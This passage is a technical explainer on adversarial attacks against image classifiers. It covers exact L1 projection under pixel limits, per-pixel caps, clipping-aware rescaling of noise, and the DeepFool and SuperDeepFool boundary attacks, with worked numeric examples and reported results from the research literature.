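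The remaining task is to find λ. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, did this by sorting. They were training models with few non-zero weights, for tasks such as text classification, but the projection is the same one that attacks need. Their method works as follows:

1. Sort the magnitudes from largest to smallest.
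2. For each j, assume that only the j largest survive. They must lose their excess over the budget in equal shares, so λ_j = (sum of the j largest − ε)/j.
3. Choose the largest j for which the j-th magnitude is still greater than λ_j.

In the example, λ_1 = 0.3, λ_2 = (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4 and λ_3 = (1.5 − 0.6)/3 = 0.3. The second magnitude, 0.5, is above λ_2, but the third, 0.1, is below λ_3, so two entries remain nonzero and λ = λ_2 = 0.4.

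Sorting n values takes time proportional to n log n. Duchi and colleagues also gave a version whose expected time is proportional to n. It picks a value at random, splits the others into larger and smaller ones, and uses a running sum to decide which group contains the cut-off.

Liu and Ye treated λ as the root of a function instead. The sum of max(|v_i| − λ, 0) falls continuously and piecewise linearly as λ grows, and λ is correct when this sum equals the budget. Bisection finds that λ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In the example, their bounds place λ between 0.3 and 0.9. The midpoint, 0.6, gives a sum of 0.3, which is too small, so λ must be smaller. The next midpoint, 0.45, gives 0.5, which is also too small, and 0.375 gives 0.65, which is too large. After these three evaluations, λ lies between 0.375 and 0.45. Each evaluation takes one pass over the values, and the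 number of passes depends on the precision required.

### Both limits together in L1

Adding the pixel range changes the formula only slightly. With lower limits l_i = −x_i and upper limits u_i = 1 − x_i, the exact projection is

δ_i = clip(sign(v_i)·max(|v_i| − λ, 0), l_i, u_i).

This resembles the shortcut of projecting and then clipping, but here λ must bring the sum to the budget after clipping. Clipping already removes some of the change, so λ can be smaller and the unclipped pixels keep more of their change. If clipping alone brings the perturbation within the budget, λ is zero.

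If the clean image is (0.8, 0, 0), with the same v and budget as before, the first pixel can rise by only 0.2. Soft thresholding for the L1 ball gives (0.5, 0.1, 0), and clipping reduces this to (0.2, 0.1, 0), which uses half the budget. The joint projection uses λ = 0.1, which gives (0.8, 0.4, 0) before clipping and (0.2, 0.4, 0) after, using the whole budget.

The last column of the table gives the increase in loss that the linear approximation predicts if v is a step from the clean image along a gradient of (9, 5, 1).

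| Method | Result | Budget used | Distance from v | Predicted increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the L1 ball, then clip | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.812 | 2.3 |
| Clip, then project onto the L1 ball | (0.133, 0.433, 0.033) | 0.6 | 0.772 | 3.4 |
| Project onto both together | (0.2, 0.4, 0) | 0.6 | 0.714 | 3.8 |

Reversing the order of the shortcut's steps uses the full budget in this case, but it reduces the change to the first pixel, where the gradient is largest.

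*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that the exact projection takes essentially as long as projecting onto the L1 ball alone. As λ grows, the formula for each entry can change at two values of λ, first when the entry drops below its pixel limit and then when it reaches zero. Sorting these 2n values identifies the segment that contains the required λ, which a single division then gives. Wang and colleagues had derived the same form of the solution in 2019 but gave no algorithm for computing it.

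Some attacks avoid projection. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) examines methods that find the point of the norm ball where the linearised loss is highest and then move part of the way towards that point, which has a simple formula for L1, L2 and L∞ balls. Because the ball is convex, these steps cannot leave it.

### *Mind the Box* and Auto-PGD for L1

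The two L1 versions of PGD that preceded *Mind the Box* both used the shortcut of projecting onto the ball and then clipping. Croce and Hein proved that the shortcut never uses more of the budget than the exact projection. It uses strictly less if v is over budget, the projection of v onto the ball falls outside the pixel range, and the exact projection uses the full budget. All three conditions hold in the example above. The shortcut therefore moves the search away from the surface of the norm ball, where the images with the highest loss probably lie.

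Croce and Hein measured this effect by simulating attack steps on random images. When a step changed fewer than about 50 values, the shortcut produced a point deep inside the norm ball, while the exact projection produced one on its surface. SLIDE, an L1 version of PGD by Tramèr and Boneh, is well within this range because it changes 31 of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at each step.

Because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, an L1 step has to spread its budget over several values. The best step changes values in order of gradient size, largest first, and moves each to the end of its range. A random pixel value can move 0.5 on average before it reaches 0 or 1, so a budget of 12 should cover about 24 values. Croce and Hein calculate an average of 24.7 for random images.

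Changing so few values per step would make progress slow, so their L1 version of Auto-PGD starts by changing many and then reduces the number. The first steps change a fifth of all values, with a step size equal to the budget. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack sets the number of values to change per step to the number changed in its best perturbation so far, divided by 1.5. If this per-step number has fallen by no more than 5% since the last check, the attack also divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. Otherwise, it resets the step size to its starting value and restarts from the best point.

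Another variant lets the attack exceed the budget at first. It runs 30% of the iterations at three times the budget, 30% at twice the budget and the last 40% at the budget itself, with an exact projection at each reduction. A point on the surface of the target ball lies inside a larger ball, where the search can reach it more easily.

Croce and Hein tested this variant on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and twelve models at a budget of 12. With 100 iterations for each attack, the variant reduced robust accuracy by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points more than SLIDE did on eleven of the models. SLIDE did better on the twelfth, whose defence distorts the gradients. Longer tests with an L1 version of AutoAttack, which combines the new attack with others, gave lower robust accuracies than those published for several models. For two models trained against several norms at once, the figures fell from 54.0% and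 53.0% to 46.8% and 46.5%.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the exact projection, because the new attack also chose its steps differently. Croce and Hein also ran the attacks with both projections on two models. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost all cases, but it improved the two older attacks only slightly. Much of the advantage over SLIDE therefore seems to come from the adaptive steps. The new attack benefited more from the exact projection, especially on a model trained for L2 robustness.

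Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores, not its gradients, had the same problem with clipping. It places its trial perturbations on the surface of the norm ball and then clips them to the pixel range. Croce and Hein found that this performed poorly in L1. They made the attack more effective by enlarging each proposed change by a factor of three and projecting the result onto the intersection of the norm ball and the pixel range.

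### Limiting the change to each pixel

An L1 budget allows large changes to a few pixels. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much the success of L1 attacks depends on such changes. They kept the L1 budget and added a cap c on the change to any single value. The exact projection keeps the same form, with tighter limits:

l_i = max(−c, −x_i) and u_i = min(c, 1 − x_i).

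They found λ with 32 bisection steps, starting from the interval between zero and the largest magnitude in v.

An attack can still use its full budget under a cap if enough values remain below their limits, as Shirian and Vadaei explain in *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026). In the three-pixel example, a cap of 0.3 changes the exact projection from (0.2, 0.4, 0) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), but the total is still 0.6. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, using a budget of 4 requires changing at least 32 values under a cap of 32/255 and at least 510 under a cap of 2/255.

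Shirian and colleagues built the joint projection into three attacks: the L1 version of Auto-PGD, SLIDE, and the minimum-norm attack FMN. They ran each attack on six normally trained models, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, with 100 classes) and ImageNet, giving 18 attack-model settings. The budget was 4 for the two CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet, and the caps ranged from 2/255 to 64/255. For each setting, they chose the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

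In all 18 settings, the selected cap was 32/255 or less, and in seven of them it was 8/255. The attacks retained a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. The selection rule guarantees that attacks retain at least 95% of their success, so the small caps are a stronger result than the 97%. For example, Auto-PGD succeeded on 89.0% of images against an ImageNet ResNet-50 without a cap, and on 85.0% when no value could change by more than 4/255. Requiring attacks to retain 99% of their original success raised the median cap from 8/255 to 32/255.

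The capped attacks might have spread their changes more widely only because they used less of the budget. To check this, Shirian and colleagues reran uncapped attacks on the same images at the L1 size of each successful capped perturbation. For Auto-PGD on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the median largest change was 0.306 without the cap and 0.063 with it. The effective number of changed values, which gives less weight to relatively small changes, rose from 37 to 90 with the cap.

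The uncapped success rates are an imperfect baseline. A cap only removes options, so a perfect search could never succeed more often with one. But on an ImageNet vision transformer, Auto-PGD's success rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search had missed many successful perturbations. At the cap selected for this setting, 4/255, the success rate was 67.25%, which is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate found. In a separate test on the ResNet-50, a cap of 64/255 raised Auto-PGD's success rate by 4.0 percentage points after one run but only 2.0 after five, so limited computation explains at least part of the effect.

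For SLIDE, the uncapped runs also used its original projection while the capped runs used the exact one, so a better projection may have offset some of the cap's harm to the attack.

The results were less consistent on models trained on attacked images. On the L1-robust model from *Mind the Box*, Auto-PGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255. On a model trained against three norms, both Auto-PGD and SLIDE needed a cap of 64/255. On two models trained against L∞ perturbations, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, every tested cap reduced Auto-PGD's success by more than 5%. This may be because L∞ training makes models resistant to small changes to many pixels, so attacks have to make large changes to a few. Shirian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

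SLIDE appeared to tolerate a cap of 4/255 on the same ImageNet model, but this result is based on only about 44 images because the attack was weak even before the cap. It had succeeded on 6.0% of images, compared with 20.8% for Auto-PGD.

### Clipping during the attack or after it

A simpler way to enforce a cap is to run the attack without it and clip the finished perturbation. Shirian and colleagues compared this with projecting at every step on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, with a ResNet-18, a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255.

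| Attack | Success when clipped afterwards | Success when projected at every step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD (L1) | 46.7% | 92.2% | 45.5 points |
| FMN (L1) | 3.8% | 91.9% | 88.1 points |

Clipping after the attack finishes permanently removes part of the perturbation. In the three-pixel example with a cap of 0.3, it turns (0.2, 0.4, 0) into (0.2, 0.3, 0) and leaves a sixth of the budget unused. An attack that projects at every step computes each new gradient at an image that is already within the cap, so later steps can move the lost change to other pixels.

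Clipping probably weakens FMN more because FMN's perturbations end just beyond the decision boundary, where removing even a small part can restore the correct class. Auto-PGD's perturbations end further inside the region of the wrong class, so more of them still cause misclassification after clipping.

The size of these differences depends on the cap. Uncapped Auto-PGD perturbations on this model typically contained changes almost five times as large as the 16/255 cap, so clipping removed much of them. Clipping a finished attack to the pixel range alone would often remove much less. The experiment covered only two attacks on one model and did not measure that loss.

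## Rescaling a perturbation to an exact size despite clipping

Some attacks choose the direction of a perturbation first and its size afterwards. A noise attack, for example, draws random values, scales them to the budget and adds them to the image. Clipping the image to the pixel range then shortens the perturbation, so the attack tests the model with a smaller one than intended. Projection cannot correct this, because it does not change perturbations that are already in the permitted set.

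Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, showed how to choose the scale so that the perturbation has exactly the intended size after clipping. For a clean image x, a direction δ and a budget ε, they look for a number η ≥ 0 such that

‖clip(x + ηδ) − x‖_p = ε.

Here δ supplies only the direction, and the finished perturbation is clip(x + ηδ) − x.

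### Why simple scaling falls short

Without clipping, scaling δ by η = ε/‖δ‖_p would give a perturbation of size ε. For a three-pixel image x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), the direction δ = (1, 1, −1) and an L2 budget of 0.5, the length of δ is √3, so η = 0.289. This would move the first pixel to 1.189 and the third to −0.089. Clipping moves them back to 1 and 0, which leaves a perturbation of (0.1, 0.289, −0.2). Its length is 0.365, so 27% of the budget is unused.

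How much clipping shortens a perturbation depends on the image and on the perturbation's size. The pixels of an MNIST digit are nearly all black or white, so about half the entries of symmetric random noise would push their pixels out of range. Clipping removes those entries, which roughly halves the squared length and leaves about 71% of the L2 length. In an ImageNet photograph, an L2 budget of 3.0 spread evenly over all 150,528 values changes each by only about two grey levels, so clipping affects only values that are already almost at the end of their range.

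Scaling the clipped perturbation up again does not give the exact size, because a larger scale causes more clipping, which then requires a still larger scale. A binary search can find the right η instead. The size after clipping never falls as η grows, so testing a value of η shows which half of the interval to keep. In the example, a search that starts between 0 and 1 tests 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.469, which give sizes of 0.548, 0.335, 0.437, 0.491 and 0.519. After these five tests, η lies between 0.4375 and 0.469.

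*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) introduced a Python library of attacks, including noise attacks that searched for the smallest noise that causes an error. Rauber and Bethge say that these earlier noise attacks handled clipping approximately, with a binary search over the scale. They object that such a search is slow and that a neural network cannot be trained through it.

### The clipped size as a function of the scale

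Let the room r_i be the distance that pixel value i can move in the direction of δ_i before it reaches the end of its range. It is 1 − x_i if δ_i is positive and x_i if δ_i is negative. As η grows, the change to the pixel grows in proportion until it has used all its room, so its magnitude is min(η|δ_i|, r_i). Raising each magnitude to the power p and adding them up gives

‖clip(x + ηδ) − x‖_p^p = Σ min(|δ_i|^p·η^p, r_i^p).

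As a function of η^p, each term rises from zero in a straight line with slope |δ_i|^p until the breakpoint (r_i/|δ_i|)^p, where the pixel reaches the limit of its allowed range, and is constant after that. The sum is therefore piecewise linear. It rises until the last breakpoint and then stays constant, so every size between zero and the maximum corresponds to exactly one η.

This derivation uses the pixel range only to compute the room r_i, so the same method works with other limits. Shirian and colleagues, for example, capped the change to any single value at c. With that cap, the room becomes the smaller of c and r_i.

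### The algorithm

Rauber and Bethge publish a short program for L2. It works as follows:

1. For each pixel value, compute the room r_i and the breakpoint r_i²/δ_i².
2. Sort the breakpoints from smallest to largest.
3. Compute the slope before each breakpoint, which is the sum of δ_i² over all pixels that still have room there.
4. Starting from zero, add up slope times interval length to get the squared size at each breakpoint.
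5. Find the first breakpoint at which the squared size is at least ε².
6. Go back along the line from that breakpoint until the squared size is exactly ε², and take the square root of the resulting η².

In the example, the rooms are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Pixel that runs out of room | Breakpoint in η² | Slope before it | Squared size at the breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |
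| Third | 0.04 | 2 | 0.03 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.09 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1 | 0.09 + 1 × 0.21 = 0.30 |

The target squared length is 0.5² = 0.25, which the perturbation first reaches on the last segment. The slope there is 1, so the program goes back from the segment's end at η² = 0.25 by (0.30 − 0.25)/1 = 0.05 and finds η² = 0.20. The scale is therefore 0.447 instead of 0.289. The finished perturbation is (0.1, 0.447, −0.2), and its length is 0.5.

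Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, and every other step takes a single pass over the values. Rauber and Bethge report no timings, so it is less clear than the paper's title suggests whether this is faster than a binary search in practice. For an ImageNet photograph, sorting needs roughly 17 comparisons per value, while a binary search needs about 20 passes to narrow η to a millionth of the starting interval. These counts are similar, so which is faster would depend on the hardware and the code. Neither method queries the model, and a forward pass through a deep network usually takes far longer than either.

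### Sizes out of reach and entries of zero

Once every pixel has reached the limit of its allowed range, increasing the scale changes nothing. In the example, the largest reachable squared size is 0.30, so no scale can produce a perturbation larger than √0.30 ≈ 0.548.

The published program doesn't handle a budget above the maximum. With ε = 0.6, it searches for the first breakpoint with a squared size of at least 0.36, finds none and stops with an index error. Rounding can cause the same error when the budget equals the maximum. A user can avoid this error by first summing r_i² over all pixels with a non-zero δ_i. If the sum is below ε², the longest possible perturbation moves each of those pixels to the end of its range.

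For dense noise, the usual budgets are far below the maximum size that clipping allows. The target size is more likely to be unreachable when the perturbation changes few pixels. For instance, if δ changes a single value that can move only 0.3 before it is clipped, δ cannot reach an L2 size of 0.5.

Entries of δ that equal zero contribute nothing to the size. The derivation leaves them out, but the program includes them and divides by zero. NumPy, the numerical library it uses, then gives a warning and returns a breakpoint of infinity, or "not a number" if the pixel value is already 1. NumPy sorts both after all ordinary numbers, so the program still finds the right scale if the other entries can reach the budget. If δ is zero everywhere, the program stops with the same index error as before.

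### A formula for each segment

Between two breakpoints, the set of pixels that have run out of room stays the same. Call these pixels C and the others U. The pixels in C contribute a fixed amount to the squared size, and the rest contribute in proportion to η², so

η² = (ε² − Σ_C r_i²) / Σ_U δ_i².

In the example, the first and third pixels are in C, which gives (0.25 − 0.01 − 0.04)/1 = 0.20. For other finite values of p, p-th powers replace the squares.

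The formula also gives the derivatives of η, which a developer needs to train a network that generates perturbations. The derivative with respect to δ_j is −ηδ_j/Σ_U δ_i² if pixel j still has room and zero if it doesn't. In the example, raising δ_2 from 1 to 1.01 lowers η by about 1%, so the final change to the second pixel stays at 0.447. It stays the same because the clipped pixels' changes are fixed and the second pixel, the only one with room, has to make up the rest of the required size.

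Ignoring these derivatives means treating η as constant during training. A longer δ would then seem to produce a larger perturbation and often a higher loss, so the network would learn to lengthen its output even though rescaling cancels the extra length.

A binary search returns one of a fixed series of midpoints. A very small change in δ normally leaves that midpoint unchanged, so the computed derivative is zero. This is easily fixed by using the search to narrow η to a single segment and then applying the formula, which gives the exact scale and its derivatives. The formula is therefore a more important contribution than the sorting, which is only one way to find the segment.

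The derivatives change abruptly at breakpoints. In the example, the third pixel reaches its clipping limit at a budget of 0.3. The scale η grows at a rate of 0.75 per unit of ε just below this budget and 1.5 just above it, where only one pixel can still absorb the increase. This seldom matters in practice, because η itself does not jump and random noise rarely lands exactly on a breakpoint. The largest reachable size is different, because the problem has no solution for any larger budget.

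Entries of zero can cause more trouble in the derivative than in the scale itself. If a developer translates the published program directly into an automatic differentiation library, the division by zero can make the derivative for such an entry "not a number" (NaN), which then spreads to the network's weights during training. Leaving zero entries out of the calculation, as the derivation does, avoids this.

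### The rule for L∞

The derivation needs a finite p, because the L∞ size is a maximum instead of a sum. L∞ has a simpler rule, which needs no sorting. Only pixels with at least ε of room can reach a change of ε, and the first to do so as η grows is the one with the largest |δ_i|. Hence

η = ε / max |δ_i|, where the maximum covers only pixels with r_i ≥ ε.

Suppose δ = (2, 1, −1) for the same image and the budget is 0.3. Simple scaling gives η = 0.3/2 = 0.15 and a clipped perturbation of (0.1, 0.15, −0.15), which is only half the intended size. Only the second pixel has room to change by 0.3, so the correct scale is 0.3/1 = 0.3, which gives a clipped perturbation of (0.1, 0.3, −0.2).

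Reaching an exact size matters less in L∞ than in L2, because a single pixel can determine the L∞ size while all the others change very little. Rescaling also would not help an attack that sets every entry to ε or −ε, because after clipping each pixel has already moved as far as ε and the valid pixel range allow.

### Exact projection in L2

Rauber and Bethge do not discuss projection, but their rescaling also solves the projection problem for L2. The following derivation shows why.

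Let v be a perturbation that an attack proposes, and suppose that it is still longer than ε after clipping. The size at η = 1 is then too large, so the correct scale is less than 1 and we can write it as η = 1/(1 + μ) for some positive μ. Let d* be the clipped version of ηv, which has length ε. For any other perturbation d, define

J(d) = ‖d − v‖₂² + μ(‖d‖₂² − ε²).

Completing the square turns the part of J that depends on d_i into (1 + μ)(d_i − ηv_i)² plus a constant. Within the limits of the pixel range, this is smallest when d_i is the clipped value of ηv_i, so d* minimises J. If d is within the budget, the last term of J is zero or negative, so ‖d − v‖₂² ≥ J(d). For d*, that term is exactly zero. Together,

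‖d − v‖₂² ≥ J(d) ≥ J(d*) = ‖d* − v‖₂².

No permitted perturbation is therefore closer to v than d*.

The running example meets the condition, because clipping v = (1, 1, −1) gives (0.1, 0.5, −0.2), whose length of 0.548 exceeds the budget. The table compares the exact projection with the two shortcuts, which apply the limits one after the other.

| Method | Result | Length | Distance from v |
|---|---|---|---|
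| Scale to the budget, then clip | (0.1, 0.289, −0.2) | 0.365 | 1.399 |
| Clip, then scale to the budget | (0.091, 0.456, −0.183) | 0.5 | 1.338 |
| Clipping-aware rescaling | (0.1, 0.447, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1.325 |

As in L1, clipping first uses the full budget but needlessly reduces the changes to the clipped pixels.

An L2 version of PGD could use this result by first clipping the proposed perturbation v. If the clipped perturbation is within the budget, it is already the exact projection, and rescaling would wrongly lengthen it. Otherwise, the attack rescales the unclipped v. Rescaling the clipped perturbation instead would give the result in the middle row of the table.

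The same reasoning gives the best single L2 step. Without the pixel range, the step that increases the linearised loss most is a multiple of the gradient g. With the pixel range, it is ηg clipped to that range, provided the range allows a step as large as the budget. The proof replaces the squared distance in J with −g·d and again completes the square. If the gradient in the example is (1, 1, −1), this step raises the linearised loss by 0.1 + 0.447 + 0.2 = 0.747. Scaling the gradient to the budget and then clipping it raises the loss by only 0.589.

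### Why rescaling is not projection in L1

In L1, projection and rescaling usually give different results, because projection subtracts the same amount from every magnitude, while rescaling multiplies every magnitude by the same factor.

The earlier L1 example illustrates the difference. The clean image is (0.8, 0, 0), the proposed perturbation is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and the budget is 0.6. The first pixel can increase by only 0.2 before clipping, so the other two entries must contribute the remaining 0.4. They add up to 0.6 before rescaling, so η = 2/3.

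| Method | Result | Distance from v | Predicted increase in loss for a gradient of (9, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping-aware rescaling | (0.2, 0.333, 0.067) | 0.720 | 3.53 |
| Exact projection | (0.2, 0.4, 0) | 0.714 | 3.80 |

Both use the whole budget, but rescaling puts part of it into the third pixel, where the gradient is small. Rescaling is still the right method for an L1 noise attack, which has to bring the given noise to a certain size, not find the nearest permitted point.

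### Noise attacks

Rauber and Bethge name the noise attack, which draws a random perturbation without using the model, as one use for their method in research on adversarial robustness. They also mention vision science, where researchers alter images by a controlled amount and measure how well people still recognise them. An exact size makes the results of such experiments comparable, whether or not a larger perturbation would do more damage.

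Foolbox's current documentation lists four clipping-aware attacks, all for L2. One adds Gaussian noise once, another adds uniform noise once, and the other two repeat these attacks with fresh noise, 100 times by default. Foolbox also offers versions that fix the size only before clipping. The documentation for version 3.0.2 listed only those versions, so the developers added the clipping-aware ones later. Foolbox has no clipping-aware noise attack for L∞ and no clipping-aware version of its gradient attacks.

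Exact scaling makes the reported noise size accurate. Rauber and Bethge also expect it to make noise attacks more effective and faster, but they give no success rates to support this. Any gain is too small to make noise a strong attack. On a black-and-white digit, correcting for clipping lengthens the noise by a factor of about 1.4, while random noise has to be roughly √784 = 28 times as long as the best perturbation to cross a flat boundary.

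Noise perturbations with the same size after clipping can also differ in how they change the image. On a black pixel, clipping removes the negative half of symmetric noise, so the pixel becomes brighter on average. White pixels become darker for the same reason. A larger scale strengthens this effect, so on images with such pixels, a noise attack partly tests how the classifier handles a loss of contrast.

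### Learned noise

The second use is to rescale noise whose distribution a network learns. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained a small generator to turn Gaussian noise into noise that misleads a classifier as often as possible. The generator processes each pixel separately, so it can learn how large and how frequent the changes should be and how they combine across colour channels, but it can't create spatial patterns. Rusak and colleagues used Rauber and Bethge's method to rescale its output to a fixed L2 size. Training the generator requires passing gradients from the classifier back through the clipping and rescaling, which uses the derivatives of η.

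Clipping can shrink a perturbation substantially. *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions* gives an L2 size of 135 for ImageNet and describes it as the average size of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 150,528 values, such noise would have an L2 size of about 194 before clipping. The figure of 135 fits the size after clipping, which means that clipping removes about 30% of the noise's L2 size.

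The supplement also specifies that Rusak and colleagues added the noise and clipped the image before normalisation, when every value still ranged from 0 to 1. Normalisation for ImageNet models usually subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. Afterwards, each channel would have its own range, and the same L2 size would correspond to a different change in the original image.

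The learned noise caused errors at a much smaller size than Gaussian or uniform noise did. Rusak and colleagues increased the noise on each image until the classifier made an error, then took the median noise size over the test images. On a normally trained ResNet-50, the median was 39.0 for Gaussian noise, 39.1 for uniform noise and 16.2 for learned noise.

Rusak and colleagues then trained the classifier and the generator against each other. In each batch, half of the images were clean, 30% carried noise from the current generator, and 20% carried noise from earlier versions so that the classifier would stay robust to them. The table shows the median perturbation sizes after this training. For learned noise, they trained four new generators against each finished classifier and averaged the results.

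| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Gaussian noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.1% | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| With Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 75.9% | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| Against the generator | 76.0% | 136.7 | 95.4 |

Classifiers trained against the generator withstood learned noise three times as large as those trained on Gaussian noise could, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. However, Rusak and colleagues did not train a generator with simple scaling for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this improvement depends on the exact rescaling.

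## Attacks that approximate the boundary by a plane

PGD uses a linear approximation of the classifier to increase the loss within a perturbation budget. The attacks in this section use the same approximation to move the input toward the decision boundary, so they need neither a budget nor a step size.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built the first widely used attack of this kind. For each rival class k, let m_k be the logit of the true class minus the logit of k, and let w_k be the direction in which this gap closes fastest, which is the gradient of k's logit minus the gradient of the true class's logit. One iteration works as follows:

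1. Compute m_k and w_k for every rival class at the current point.
2. Treat each gap as linear, which turns each boundary into a plane at distance m_k/‖w_k‖₂.
3. Pick the class s with the nearest plane and move straight to it, by m_s·w_s/‖w_s‖₂².
4. Stop if the classifier now makes an error. Otherwise repeat from the new point.

With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. It tends to converge to the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. For other norms, the distance uses the dual norm instead of the L2 norm, which also changes the step. The L∞ step is sign(w_s)·m_s/‖w_s‖₁.

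In the original tests, DeepFool's average perturbation on a CIFAR-10 network was 2.3% of the image's L2 length. The older optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues needed 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. FGSM needed 12%, but that comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM is an L∞ attack and had to use a single perturbation size for all images, large enough to cause errors on 90% of them.

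Researchers still use the original algorithm. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) measures worst-case robustness with it, and *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies it to images already detected as adversarial.

### Why DeepFool stops too far away

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. The two-pixel example used earlier for PGD shows why. Its margin is m = 1.1 − 10a − 2b + 100ab, where a and b are the changes to the two pixels, so its boundary is curved. Ignoring the pixel range and the final 2% overshoot, DeepFool takes two steps.

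| Step | Perturbation (a, b) | Margin | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.106, 0.021) | 0.22 | 0.108 |
| 2 | (0.119, 0.007) | −0.02 | 0.119 |

The nearest boundary point is (0.085, −0.039), at a distance of 0.0933, so DeepFool's perturbation is 28% too long. The first step raises the second pixel, although reaching the nearest boundary point requires lowering it. The second step minimizes the distance to the new plane from the current point rather than from the clean image, so it corrects only part of this error.

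The perturbation is longer than necessary for two reasons. First, the last step goes slightly past the boundary. Shrinking the perturbation until it just touches the boundary reduces its length to 0.117. The rest of the excess length comes from the perturbation's direction. A perturbation that reaches the nearest boundary point must be perpendicular to the boundary there, so the cosine of its angle with the gradient at that point is 1. In the example, the cosine is 0.65 after the shrinking.

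*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) measured both faults on CIFAR-10 networks. On a ResNet-18, DeepFool's perturbations often still caused errors when scaled down to about 90% of their length. The average cosine was 0.89 for LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 for the ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a larger WideResNet. The direction was therefore the bigger problem on modern networks. A line search back towards the clean image shortened DeepFool's perturbations on the WideResNet from 0.19 to 0.16, while the improved attack reached 0.10 without a line search.

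### SuperDeepFool

That attack, SuperDeepFool, adds one step. It runs DeepFool until the classifier makes an error, computes the gradient w at that point x̃, and draws a plane through x̃ perpendicular to w. It then returns to the clean image x and moves to the nearest point of this plane:

x + w·((x̃ − x)·w)/‖w‖₂².

If the classifier is correct at the new point, the cycle repeats from there. In the example, the plane through (0.119, 0.007) leads to (0.052, −0.056), where the margin is 0.40. DeepFool then crosses the boundary at (0.077, −0.061), a perturbation of length 0.098, and the next cycle crosses it at a length of 0.094.

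The table gives median L2 sizes from the designers' own tests, with the average number of gradient computations in brackets. FAB is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, described below.

| Model | DeepFool | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet, normal training | 0.26 (14) | 0.11 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, normal training | 0.31 (23) | 0.10 (900) | 0.09 (37) |
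| ImageNet ResNet-50, trained on attacked images | 1.36 (34) | 0.81 (900) | 0.80 (49) |
| MNIST network with robust training | 5.31 (43) | 3.34 (10,000) | 1.37 (52) |

SuperDeepFool's advantage over FAB is mostly speed, except on MNIST. Another attack, ALMA, found a smaller median perturbation on MNIST, 1.26, using 1,000 gradient computations. SuperDeepFool's advantage over plain DeepFool is much larger, so a study that measures robustness with DeepFool alone may overstate the distance to the boundary by a factor of three or more.

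Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the gradient, each of the two steps can converge when repeated on its own, but they have no guarantee for the combination. A version that aims at a chosen class failed on 1.8% of images, and they could not identify why.

SuperDeepFool also ignores the pixel range during the search and clips the finished image. This hardly matters for a CIFAR-10 photograph, where a perturbation of size 0.09 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by less than half a grey level. It matters more for MNIST, where perturbations are larger and most pixels are black or white.

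### The nearest point of a plane within the pixel range

Clipping can stop a step from reaching the boundary. Suppose a two-pixel image is x = (0.95, 0.5), the margin is 1 and w = (3, 4), so a step δ reaches the plane if w·δ = 1. The shortest such step is w/25 = (0.12, 0.16), with length 0.2, but it would raise the first pixel to 1.07. Clipping that pixel to 1 reduces the step to (0.05, 0.16), which removes only 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.16 = 0.79 of the margin, so the image stays on the correct side.

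The shortest step that stays within the pixel range changes the first pixel by 0.05, the most the range allows, and this removes 0.15 of the margin. The second pixel must then change by 0.85/4 = 0.2125 to remove the remaining 0.85. The step is (0.05, 0.2125), with length 0.218.

With thousands of pixels, the attack has to find out which ones reach their limits. For L2, the problem is to minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to w·δ = m and −x_i ≤ δ_i ≤ 1 − x_i. Changing δ_i slightly further adds to the squared length at a rate of 2δ_i and removes margin at a rate of w_i, so each unit of margin costs 2δ_i/w_i. If this cost differed between two pixels that both had room, shifting some of the change to the cheaper one would shorten the step. All pixels with room therefore have the same ratio δ_i/w_i, which leaves a single unknown number λ:

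δ_i = clip(λw_i, −x_i, 1 − x_i).

This is the same clipped ray as in clipping-aware rescaling, with w as the direction, but λ grows until the step removes the whole margin rather than until it reaches a given size.

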